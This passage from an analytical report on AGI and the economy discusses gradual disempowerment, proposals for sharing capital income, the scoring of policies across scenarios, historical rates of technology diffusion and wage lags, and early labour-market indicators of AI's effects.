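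Pensioners are an imperfect comparison. Workers pay for pensions, and most expect to grow old themselves, but the owners of AI would not expect to become unemployed workers. The evidence counts against the claim that support *must* end when labour loses its value, but it doesn't show that support would survive if almost everyone needed it.

### Mass armies

Governments have also needed people to fight. In 1918, after more than three years of war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, which almost tripled the electorate. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised mass armies in the First World War raised their top tax rates much more than those that did not. They think that because ordinary people had fought, voters demanded that the rich pay.

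But conscription often came without a say in government. Prussia had conscription from 1814 but still gave richer men's votes more weight in 1918. Japan introduced conscription in 1873 but didn't give men the vote regardless of wealth until 1925. Voting rights have also survived the end of conscription. The US ended its draft in 1973, and no group of Americans lost the vote as a result. The US still needed volunteer soldiers and taxpayers, however, so this is only weak evidence about a state that needs neither.

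Carvalho uses Japan's samurai as an example of people who lost their social position along with their military value. Conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat these highly skilled swordsmen, and the samurai's privileges soon disappeared. The comparison with AI is limited because ordinary people replaced the samurai, whereas autonomous weapons could let a few people do without human soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, as Philippine troops did in 1986, but an army of machines might obey whoever controlled it. No earlier army offers a good test of that possibility.

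The evidence on surveillance is more direct. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and co-authors, who found that Chinese local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases help them prevent further unrest. This supports the claim that AI can make protest less threatening to governments, at least where the state already restricts it.

### Would people let it happen?

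Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out serious opposition because they include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, job losses weaken workers, who then get less protection and lose more jobs. He wants Kulveit and other writers to specify the social mechanism, meaning who acts, how they understand what is happening and why their opposition fails.

He also thinks people might react so strongly to the expectation of advanced AI that society changes abruptly before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as a door: inventors open it, but people decide whether to walk through.

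Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that competition pushes people to adopt AI, since a country that restricts it may fall behind one that doesn't. They could also reply that resistance needs leverage, which AI takes away. An example with invented numbers shows when the second reply works. Suppose the pressure on a government is the percentage of people who protest multiplied by the fraction of their original leverage they still have, and the government gives in when pressure reaches 10. The protest movement grows by 5 percent of the population each year.

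| How leverage and protest develop | Highest pressure | Does the government give in? |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage falls to zero over ten years; protest starts at once | 12.5 | Yes, in the third year |
| Leverage falls to zero over five years; protest starts at once | 6.3 | No |
| Leverage falls to zero over ten years; protest starts after five | 3.1 | No |

Slow change helps the opposition, which is a difficulty for an account that depends on gradual change. The best reply is in the last row of the table: losses may be too small at first to provoke anyone. That is a claim about how people behave, and it needs evidence. AI is already a political issue even though recent job losses have been modest, which suggests that people don't always wait for large losses before they react.

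A government that makes concessions in the third year could withdraw them in the tenth, when people have no leverage left. Concessions would last longer if they gave people a source of power that didn't depend on their labour.

### Changing the economic system

O'Neill and colleagues think the economic system has to change first. They argue that companies competing for profit and growth will build AI that serves those aims, even if engineers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend. Their alternative comes from post-growth economics, which aims to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits instead of raising GDP. AI companies would become non-profits or cooperatives, and countries would develop AI jointly and govern it as a global commons. Governments would cap the energy or computing power that data centres use and favour AI tools over agents that act on their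 own.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that redistributing income is not enough, because unequal wealth would still produce unequal power. They also suggest using the gains from AI to fund socially valuable jobs, since a basic income might leave people without a sense of purpose. Earlier research found that automatable jobs are less satisfying. When O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations using estimates from 2023, that pattern weakened or even reversed, because AI could now take over work that people enjoy, such as teaching and therapy.

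Parts of the argument are weak. O'Neill and colleagues write that developing AGI in a growth-oriented economy would train it to pursue growth, but a company can seek profit without giving its AI systems that goal. Collective ownership also doesn't restore governments' dependence on their people, because a state that owned all the AI would need its citizens' labour no more than a private owner would. People would still depend on elections that the state had to respect. And a country that capped its computing power might fall behind its rivals unless they agreed to do the same.

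Carvalho prefers to keep private companies but limit their power. He wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy a person or firm controls, in addition to considering prices and innovation. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens did with many officials, so that money has less influence over who governs.

### Ways to share income from capital

Trammell and Ho compare what citizens would get under the main proposals, leaving aside how a government would raise the money. Their version of AGI includes full robotics. They order the proposals by how much control over capital each gives to citizens. The last column below adds what each proposal depends on.

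| Proposal | What citizens can control | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Owners' willingness to give |
| Universal basic income: cash for everyone | Votes for a government that taxes and regulates firms | Elections and tax collection |
| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares and pays out dividends | Votes for a government that is also a shareholder | Elections and property rights |
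| Universal basic capital: everyone gets their own shares | Dividends and, usually, shareholder votes | Property rights |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines that their owners can direct, shut down or destroy | Physical control of the switches |

Universal basic services, such as free housing and food, don't fit neatly on this scale because they concern what people receive rather than what they own.

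Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons for the state to give people shares directly, even if they could buy shares with a basic income. People might save too little because they are used to living on wages. Concentrated ownership could also endanger everyone, especially if the richest people could build armies of drones. And a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

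But owning shares doesn't guarantee control. In one of Carvalho's examples, an investor buys 51 percent of a company, which buys 51 percent of ten others, each of which buys 51 percent of ten more. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion in total but is entitled to only about 30 percent of their profits. Even if citizens owned all the other shares, the investor could outvote them in every company.

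A public fund would also have to reinvest to keep its share of capital as the economy grows. Suppose capital earns 93 percent of national income, as in one row of the compute example in the previous part on the long run, and the fund owns a fifth of the capital. The fund then receives 18.6 percent of national income. If it pays out everything while other owners reinvest half their income, its share of capital will shrink every year. To keep its fifth, it has to reinvest half as well, which leaves about 9 percent of national income for citizens.

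Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches may sound cartoonish and that installing them on critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous. They include the switches because turning off a machine would work like a strike, replacing the leverage that workers had lost. Like strikers, the owners would give up income when they used a switch, so it would be most useful to people with something else to live on.

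### Scoring policies across scenarios

Korinek advised governments to test their policies against several scenarios. A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, does this for 24 labour, welfare and tax policies, under conditions that range from mild disruption to an economy that needs no human labour. Several AI agents evaluate the policies automatically. The paper recommends phasing in measures, with a negative income tax at the centre and targeted industrial policy in support.

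Under a negative income tax, people with low incomes receive money from the tax system instead of paying into it. If the government guaranteed everyone $12,000 a year and reduced the payment by 40 cents for every dollar earned, someone who earned $10,000 would receive another $8,000, and payments would stop at earnings of $30,000. The policy suits an uncertain future because payments rise automatically as wages fall. But if wages disappeared, everyone without capital would receive the full $12,000, much as with a basic income, and the government could no longer fund the payments by taxing wages.

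The paper calls its strategy "least regret". One standard way to find such a policy is to ask how much worse it does in each scenario than the best alternative, and then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. **The scores below are invented for illustration.**

| Policy | Mild disruption | No paid work | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 7 | 2 |
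| Shares for every citizen | 4 | 9 | 4 |

The negative income tax comes out best here. But a scorer might worry that people without work would have no way to defend their payments, and lower the tax's score in the last scenario from 7 to 4. Its largest shortfall would then be 5, and shares for every citizen would come out best. On Trammell and Ho's scale, a negative income tax gives people no more control over capital than a basic income does, so the recommendation depends on how much weight the scoring gives to political power.

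A companion essay with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), does consider political power. It evaluates eleven policies by their effects on welfare, agency and democratic empowerment, and by their feasibility and their durability across scenarios. These criteria can conflict. For example, giving every citizen a large stake in AI companies may increase people's agency more than a negative income tax would, but be much harder to pass into law.

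Automated scoring can apply the same criteria to every policy and makes it easy to check whether a ranking changes under different assumptions. It can't establish how well a policy would work in an economy nobody has seen. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers built with language models, which researchers could check against census and labour statistics. No such statistics exist for a society without paid work. Even for today's labour markets, the paper presents these simulations as most likely a complement to other methods, useful for suggesting and testing hypotheses.

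Agreement among the agents is also weak evidence if they run on the same model, as with simulated expert panels. Researchers could partly test the agents by asking them to predict the results of past policies. For example, the US ran four negative income tax experiments between 1968 and 1982, in which recipients worked somewhat less. However, the models' training data may include these results. Accurate predictions would also be better evidence that the agents can simulate a world with mild disruption than one where people have no work to give up.

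Google also has a financial interest in the answer. Jacobs and Imas work for Google DeepMind, and their essay appears on the site of the DeepMind Institute, which Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, describes as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company. A negative income tax funded from general revenue would leave Google in control of its AI, whereas compulsory share transfers, stricter competition rules or non-profit ownership could cost it a great deal. Competition policy and Carvalho's randomly chosen legislators fall outside the paper's three categories of labour, welfare and tax.

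This interest doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and the general approach has support from outside the industry. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) also compares policies across AI scenarios and favours those that work well in several. A company's interest could most easily affect the result through the choice of policies and criteria, so outside researchers would learn most by rerunning the evaluation with ownership reforms included and their own weights for political power.

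## Checking the economics against history

No country has run its economy on AGI, but scenarios also make claims that can be compared with past cases, such as how fast a technology spreads and what happens to the people it displaces. Provided the author doesn't pick them to suit the answer, past cases can show which of a scenario's numbers would be unusual, though they can't confirm the scenario.

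### A procedure for comparing

1. Turn the scenario's claim into a number over a stated period. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, for example, diffusion rises from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years.
2. Choose past cases by a written rule before looking up how they turned out. "Every technology with yearly records of how much people used it" is such a rule. "Electricity, because it was slow" is not.
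3. List where the comparison breaks, and note whether each difference would make AI spread faster or slower, or treat workers better or worse.
4. Record which parameter values the cases make hard to defend and which they leave open.

The second step is the hardest to follow honestly because economists already know how the famous cases ended. Most historical data on diffusion also come from technologies that succeeded, so economists can learn little from them about how often promising technologies fail to catch on.

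### How fast technologies spread

Economists often describe diffusion with an S-shaped logistic curve. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted one to the share of corn acreage that farmers in 31 US states planted with hybrid seed:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share in year t, K is the ceiling it approaches, b is the speed, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. With b at 1, use rises from 12 to 88 percent in four years. Iowa was about that fast. Its farmers planted 6 percent of their corn acreage with hybrids in 1935 and 90 percent in 1940. The speed was 0.51 in Alabama and 0.34 in Tennessee.

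The South also started later. Georgia reached a tenth of its ceiling around 1948, twelve years after Iowa. Griliches warned against blaming southern farmers for this, because breeders had to develop hybrids for each region and few good ones existed for the Southeast until the mid-1940s. Scenarios should likewise distinguish what AI can do in a particular workplace from how readily people there accept it.

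*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes much of the speed with which farmers adopted hybrid corn, once they could buy suitable seed, to profit. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20 percent more almost everywhere, so farmers with good land and large fields gained the most and switched fastest. Even they were cautious, and almost nobody planted only hybrids the first time. *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought* (Sutch, 2011) gives chance a larger role, arguing that the drought showed how well hybrids coped with dry weather and that the resulting sales paid for research into better varieties.

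Electric motors spread much more slowly. Horsepower figures in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* imply that these motors supplied 5 percent of the power driving US factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Their speed between 1899 and 1919 was therefore about 0.155, less than a sixth of Iowa's.

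Factory owners had good reason to wait, because it rarely paid to scrap a working plant designed around steam or water power, as David and Wright (1999) point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Many owners used an electric motor to turn the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let engineers build single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order the work required. Manufacturing productivity, measured against both labour and capital, grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year.

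Half the machinery ran on electricity before most of the benefit appeared. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared computers to electricity to explain why heavy investment in computers had not yet raised measured productivity much. Korinek and colleagues' model, by contrast, gives firms the full gain on a task as soon as they use AI for it, so it could overstate the early gains even if its assumptions about diffusion were exactly right.

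Technologies have taken decades to spread between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* estimates 41 years for 31, including newer digital and energy technologies.

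Those averages are a poor guide to how fast American firms will adopt AI, because they include poor countries and nineteenth-century machines, and newer technologies have arrived sooner. The averages matter more for a worldwide scenario. According to *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, even after a technology arrives, developing economies use it only about half as intensively as advanced ones. Anyone writing a scenario in which every country relies on AGI equally would have to explain why this gap had closed.

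### Replacing a scenario's diffusion with a historical rate

Korinek and colleagues also use logistic curves for diffusion, with a ceiling of 100 percent. Their substantial scenario goes from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 40 percent at the start of 2030, which requires a speed of 0.51, the same as that of hybrid corn in Alabama. The extreme scenario requires 0.74, which is between the speeds for hybrid corn in Ohio (0.69) and Illinois (0.79).

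The table below keeps each scenario's assumptions about what AI can do and changes only the speed of diffusion. It uses Korinek and colleagues' shortcut formula for output, in which the gain in log GDP is proportional to diffusion.

| Pace of diffusion | Speed, b | Diffusion in 2030 | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories, 1899–1919 | 0.155 | 16% | 3.5% | 10% |
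| Hybrid corn in Tennessee | 0.34 | 27% | 6% | 17% |
| Hybrid corn in Alabama | 0.51 | 40% | 9% | 26% |
| Hybrid corn in Illinois | 0.79 | 64% | 15% | 44% |
| The scenario's own assumption | 0.51 or 0.74 | 40% or 60% | 9% | 41% |

With the diffusion of electric motors, the extreme scenario's AI adds about as much to GDP by 2030 as the substantial scenario's AI does at its own pace. (The shortcut ignores people who are between jobs, so it overstates the gain most when AI spreads fastest.)

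History therefore makes the extreme scenario's pace hard to defend for any use of AI that requires a firm to reorganise, though it doesn't rule that pace out. A farmer could try hybrid seed in one field and compare the harvest, and an employee can similarly try asking a chatbot to check a contract. But a hospital that wants AI agents to run its admissions has to change its software, staffing and legal responsibilities together, which is closer to rebuilding a factory.

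If AI spread at the pace electric motors did, it would still reach the extreme scenario's 60 percent, but not until 2043. For a post-AGI scenario, this slower pace would mainly lengthen the transition beforehand.

The logistic curve may itself be too optimistic. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that technologies don't follow the curve when researchers measure how intensively people use them. For example, the speed at which electric motors spread fell from 0.19 in 1899–1909 to 0.12 in each of the next two decades and 0.05 in the 1930s. Extending the first decade's curve would have predicted 93 percent for 1929, which was 15 points too high.

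### Do new tasks keep up?

New kinds of work are part of the reason automation has not left most people without jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated the effects of automation and new tasks on US labour demand in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand for labour by about 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent.

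The researchers inferred changes in tasks from the share of each industry's income that went to workers. They removed the part that changes in wages and capital costs could explain, then treated the remaining falls as automation and the remaining rises as new tasks. They also assumed that in any five-year period an industry either automated tasks or added new ones, but not both. Anything else that shifted income between workers and owners, such as weaker unions or more powerful firms, could therefore show up as a change in tasks.

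Scenario writers can project these estimates forward as a ratio or as a rate. Korinek and colleagues use the ratio of new tasks to automated ones. In recent history, one new task has appeared for every two automated, so their modest scenario assumes a ratio of 0.5. Their extreme scenario assumes zero, which looks unprecedented. But new tasks may instead appear at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of automation, as people slowly discover what to do with a technology. Even at the faster postwar rate, new tasks would restore only about 1.6 percent of labour demand by 2030.

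| Scenario | Work automated from mid-2026 to 2030 | New tasks per automated task at the postwar pace | Assumed in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.3% | More than 1 | 0.5 |
| Substantial | 8% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Extreme | 26% | 0.06 | 0 |

By this measure, the extreme scenario's zero is close to the historical pace. The same data can make zero look either unprecedented or nearly normal, and the historical record can't show which reading is right because automation has never moved this fast. A scenario that combines very rapid automation with a ratio of 0.5 needs an explanation of why people would invent new work many times faster than before.

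### Wages during the Industrial Revolution

Early industrial Britain is the best-known case of wages lagging behind productivity for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen named this lag "Engels' pause" in a 2009 paper, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of factory towns in the 1840s. In the estimates Allen used, output per worker rose by 46 percent from 1780 to 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

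In the extreme scenario, output per employed person in 2030 is about 45 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the average wage is 9.7 percent higher. Britain had almost the same split between output and wage growth, but over sixty years rather than less than four.

Allen's explanation also resembles the mechanism in the 2030 model. In his account, new machinery made capital scarce and profitable, so its owners took most of the gain. Wages caught up only after the owners had reinvested enough of their profits. If he is right, an author who assumes that wages keep pace with output from the start has to explain why capital would be easier to add this time.

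His critics dispute both the figures and the cause. Gregory Clark built a different price index and found faster wage growth over the same decades. In a 2022 paper, Nicholas Crafts agreed that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output per worker, but found that labour's share of income changed little. Workers spent much of their pay on food, which became more expensive relative to the cloth and other goods they made. Their wages roughly kept up with output per worker when measured against the prices of what they produced.

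On Crafts's account, Britain's experience shows that cheap manufactures don't help people much if food and housing stay expensive, but it isn't a precedent for a collapse in the labour share. It is still evidence against assuming that rising output quickly raises living standards. Wars, bad harvests and rapid population growth also held wages down, so machines were not the only cause of the lag.

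The recovery after 1840 also doesn't mean there will be another. Factories, railways and offices still needed more people as they expanded, which wouldn't be true in a scenario where AI does all the work.

### What happened to displaced workers

Average wages don't show what happens to people who lose their jobs. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left during a mass layoff. Five years later, these workers still earned about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. Even those who found work at similar firms had large earnings losses.

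Losing a job reduces later earnings more when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the following two decades if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is about 12 percent.

Most of these layoffs had nothing to do with new technology. Telephone operators are a closer match. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) studied how mechanical switching replaced them in American cities between 1920 and 1940, when operating a switchboard was a common job for young women. Existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work a decade later. Younger women, who might have become operators, found other jobs, such as secretarial and restaurant work, and their overall employment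 didn't fall.

A society can therefore adjust well even when displaced workers do not. But the operators were only one occupation, and offices were hiring. When AI takes over work in most offices at once, younger workers may have no comparable jobs to take.

The 2030 model leaves out the pay cut that comes with a change of occupation, which is hard to defend given the historical record. Korinek and colleagues themselves cite losses of 10 to 20 percent among displaced people who find new work. If those who moved into other occupations earned 15 percent less than established workers, total labour income in the extreme scenario would be about 1 percent lower, turning its gain of 0.5 percent into a small loss. This estimate is rough because the historical losses are measured against what people would have earned in their old jobs.

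The speed of job losses also affects whether retirements can absorb them. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment shrinks by about 7 percent a year. With forty-year careers, only about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so most of the losses have to fall on people in mid-career. If the same decline took 17 years, as the diffusion of electric motors implies, it would be about 1.4 percent a year, and employers could manage it by not replacing people who retired.

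### Is growth already accelerating?

Models in which automated research makes growth explode predict earlier changes that should show up in economic data. William Nordhaus tested for these changes in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, a rate that even the extreme scenario doesn't reach.

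On the demand side, he asked whether people spend a growing share of their income on information goods as these get cheaper. If they don't, the slow-growing parts of the economy take up a growing share of spending and hold back total growth. He found that goods with rapidly falling prices had generally not gained a larger share.

On the supply side, growth can accelerate without limit if capital replaces labour easily enough. If this is under way, capital's share of income should rise, capital should grow faster than output, information technology should make up more of the capital stock, and productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. Only two of these signs had appeared, the rise in capital's share of income and the rise in information technology's share of capital. Extending those two trends still put a singularity many decades away.

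Nordhaus's data end before generative AI came into use, so his result describes the economy before that point. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) makes the older record look even less explosive. It finds that productivity in many countries has risen by roughly constant amounts, so percentage growth tends to decline.

The 1920s show why no single test is enough. By 1929, annual growth in manufacturing productivity had jumped from under 1 percent to over 5 percent, but it did not keep climbing. An economist who looked only at productivity might have expected it to. The capital tests would have given reason for caution, since David and Wright report that capital fell relative to output in all but two of seventeen industry groups during that decade. Real hourly wages were also 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier, partly because immigration from Europe had stopped, so scarce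 labour, as well as electricity, may have contributed to the productivity surge.

In the extreme scenario, the capital stock grows about 18 percent more than output by 2030, and capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent. Several of Nordhaus's signs would appear together within a few years. The modest scenario would barely affect any of them, so their absence would be consistent with either that scenario or an economy without AI.

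### Does AI break the pattern?

The historical evidence so far comes from technologies that did some tasks and left others to people. Steam engines needed operators, and cheap cloth needed sellers. Many economists who expect AGI to be different argue that workers prospered because their labor remained scarce for some tasks, and that a machine able to do every task would end that scarcity. If they are right, the long record of recovery is weak evidence about how workers would fare after AGI.

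The usual comparison is between human workers and horses, which the economist Wassily Leontief made in 1983. Railways and growing cities at first increased the demand for horses, because goods had to be hauled to and from stations. The US had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900. Engines then took over the remaining work, and by 1960 only about 3 million of the animals were left. Gregory Clark has pointed out that there was always some wage at which a horse could have stayed employed, but that wage no longer covered its feed.

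The comparison with horses shows that demand for labor can grow for decades before it collapses, so rising wages during the early spread of AI would not prove that they will last. It is a weaker guide to what people would do, because people, unlike horses, can own shares, vote, and pay each other for company and care.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the opposing case. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't mean that AI is trivial. They distinguish progress in AI methods from product development and adoption, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, safety requirements slow it further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades, and they expect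 a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

The arguments bear on different parts of a scenario:

| Implication | If AI can do every task | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of diffusion | Unaffected, unless AI also does the work of adoption | Slow, especially where mistakes are costly |
| New human tasks | AI does most of them too | They continue, many of them in supervising AI |
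| Wages | May rise at first, then fall towards the cost of the machine | May lag, then follow productivity |
| Displaced workers | Have fewer and fewer jobs to move to | Suffer losses like those after past layoffs, over a longer period |
| Growth | Can accelerate, because firms can build more workers | Stays limited by the slowest parts of the economy |

AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) reconciles the two views by treating them as successive phases, in which AI first resembles earlier waves of automation and later forces a new kind of economy. This fits both the evidence on how long diffusion takes and the horse argument about where the change ends. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that the second phase has to come. If the law keeps requiring a human judge or doctor, or customers keep preferring one, adoption could stay limited permanently.

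Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can do the work of adoption. An AI that can do every task can connect software, redesign an office and train staff, so the delays that slowed the adoption of electric motors would shrink. Other delays come from decisions that people keep for themselves. A legislature takes time to change liability law however good the draft is, and the owner of a profitable old plant may prefer to wait until it wears out before replacing it. Griliches found that larger profits from adopting a new technology shorten this kind of waiting, which suggests that AGI would spread fastest where one owner can make the decision and keep the gain.

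## Checking a scenario against incoming data

To tell from new data which scenario an economy is following, an author needs indicators, which are observable quantities whose movement would favour one scenario over another. The author should also decide in advance which readings would support which scenario, because inconvenient readings are easy to explain away afterwards.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades eight of the major predictions in an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Based on evidence from mid-2026, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

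A reading is stronger evidence if it is much more likely under one scenario than under another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economist considers two scenarios equally likely. If flat unemployment has a 95 percent chance in the first and an 85 percent chance in the second, seeing it raises her probability for the first only to 53 percent. If the chances are 80 and 20 percent, her probability rises to 80 percent. So the scenarios need to differ on an indicator soon, and by more than its usual noise. Statisticians also need to publish it often, since an annual figure is of little use in a transition that may take three or four years.

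### Scenarios that look alike at first

The three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues wrote for 2030 start from the same readings of tasks affected and diffusion in mid-2026 (0.14 × 0.10, or 1.4 percent of all work). Their formula for how these two shares grow gives the following paths:

| Share of all work that involves AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
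| January 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| January 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

Even in the extreme scenario, AI takes part in less than 3 percent of work in January 2027. Today's quiet labour market is therefore weak evidence that AI's effects will stay small. Korinek and colleagues say that nobody can yet rule out any of the three scenarios, though it may become clearer within a year or two which of them fits.

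The 10 percent figure for diffusion is a judgment, so the levels in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Growth is a safer indicator because an error of the same factor at both dates cancels out. Between mid-2026 and January 2028, AI's share of work grows 1.6-fold in the modest scenario, 2.8-fold in the substantial one and 5.3-fold in the extreme one. An author could decide now to count growth below twofold as evidence for the modest scenario and growth above fourfold as evidence for the extreme one. This requires the same survey question at both dates, and the Census Bureau has already changed its wording twice.

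Two of the model's assumptions differ between scenarios from the start, so data on them might distinguish the scenarios sooner. One is the automation share, which is 50 percent in the modest scenario and 90 percent in the extreme one. The other is how easily unemployed people change occupation. In normal times, about 19 percent of cognitive workers who find a job after unemployment move to another kind of work. Under the extreme scenario's harsher assumption, this would fall to about 5 percent if hiring rates stayed the same. The US government's monthly household survey records such moves. But Korinek and colleagues chose the harsher value partly to represent a time when many people are looking for work at once, so a figure near 19 percent today would be only weak evidence against the extreme scenario.

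The labour share should move next. The model's approximate formulas give a share of nearly 60 percent in January 2028 in the modest scenario and between 56 and 57 percent in the extreme one. The US labour share fell by just over four points in the four decades after 1980, so a fall of three points in under two years would be easy to notice.

Recessions make it harder to set any threshold for job losses. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. If so, automation could displace few workers for several years and then many at once. Total unemployment would rise in a recession anyway, so an author would have to compare losses in jobs that are exposed to AI with losses in jobs that are not.

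### Pay in exposed occupations

Economists have not found large job losses from AI across a whole economy. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the shares of US workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure have stayed steady since ChatGPT's release. That finding came from Yale's Budget Lab, which still saw no clear signal in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Economists disagree more about AI's effects on pay and young workers.

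Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark, including accountants, software developers and teachers. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered their survey. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records and compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. They found no average effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains earned no more as a result.

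Tasks changed more than pay did. About 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI at workplaces that promoted it, compared with about 8 percent at workplaces that didn't. This counts against the extreme scenario's assumption that AI creates no new tasks for people, though it doesn't show whether the new tasks make up for the automated ones.

In the US, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared occupations using official wage statistics, job adverts and employment records. It found that in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure, wages fell by 4.9 percent, advertised pay by 8.7 percent and starting pay by 10.8 percent relative to occupations at the 10th percentile, with no detectable change in employment. Their earlier paper, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), compared firms using records for 138 million workers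 and found that average wages at exposed firms fell 4.5 percent relative to other firms.

The Danish comparison can't detect an effect that reaches users and non-users alike. If AI lowers what all accountants can charge, both groups lose equally. A comparison between occupations can detect this, but it may also pick up anything else that hit office jobs after 2022, such as higher interest rates. But the choice of method doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, also compared occupations and found that earnings rose in highly exposed ones.

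This dispute matters for choosing between scenarios. By 2030, cognitive wages fall relative to other wages by about 0.7 percent in the modest scenario, 6 percent in the substantial one and 34 percent in the extreme one. If Azar and colleagues are right, much of the substantial scenario's change has already happened. The comparison is rough, because Azar and colleagues contrast very exposed jobs with barely exposed ones, while the model averages over two broad groups. Starting pay still looks like a promising early indicator, since employers can change it without cutting current employees' wages.

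### Young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Smith's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) presents their update to June 2026. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) use résumé data on 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms, and count a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised jobs integrating generative AI into its work. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examines hiring in France. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) uses the US household survey for June to August 2026.

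| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| Smith | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed US jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs; a year earlier the gap was 15% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior employment falls at US firms that adopt AI; senior employment hardly changes |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Early-career employment falls in exposed Danish occupations, but no more at workplaces that encourage AI |
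| Bergeaud and colleagues | Permanent hires of young people fall more in exposed French occupations, but fewer contracts end too |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment among recent US graduates does not rise significantly |

Both US studies of junior employment attribute the decline mainly to slower hiring, so hiring rates should give an earlier warning than layoffs. Job adverts may give an even earlier warning, but their total number is misleading. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, notes that hiring has slowed generally since late 2022, so it tests whether adverts fell more in exposed occupations. In a World Bank study of 285 million US adverts, Liu, Wang and Yu compare occupations that are similarly exposed to AI but differ in how easily it could replace the worker.

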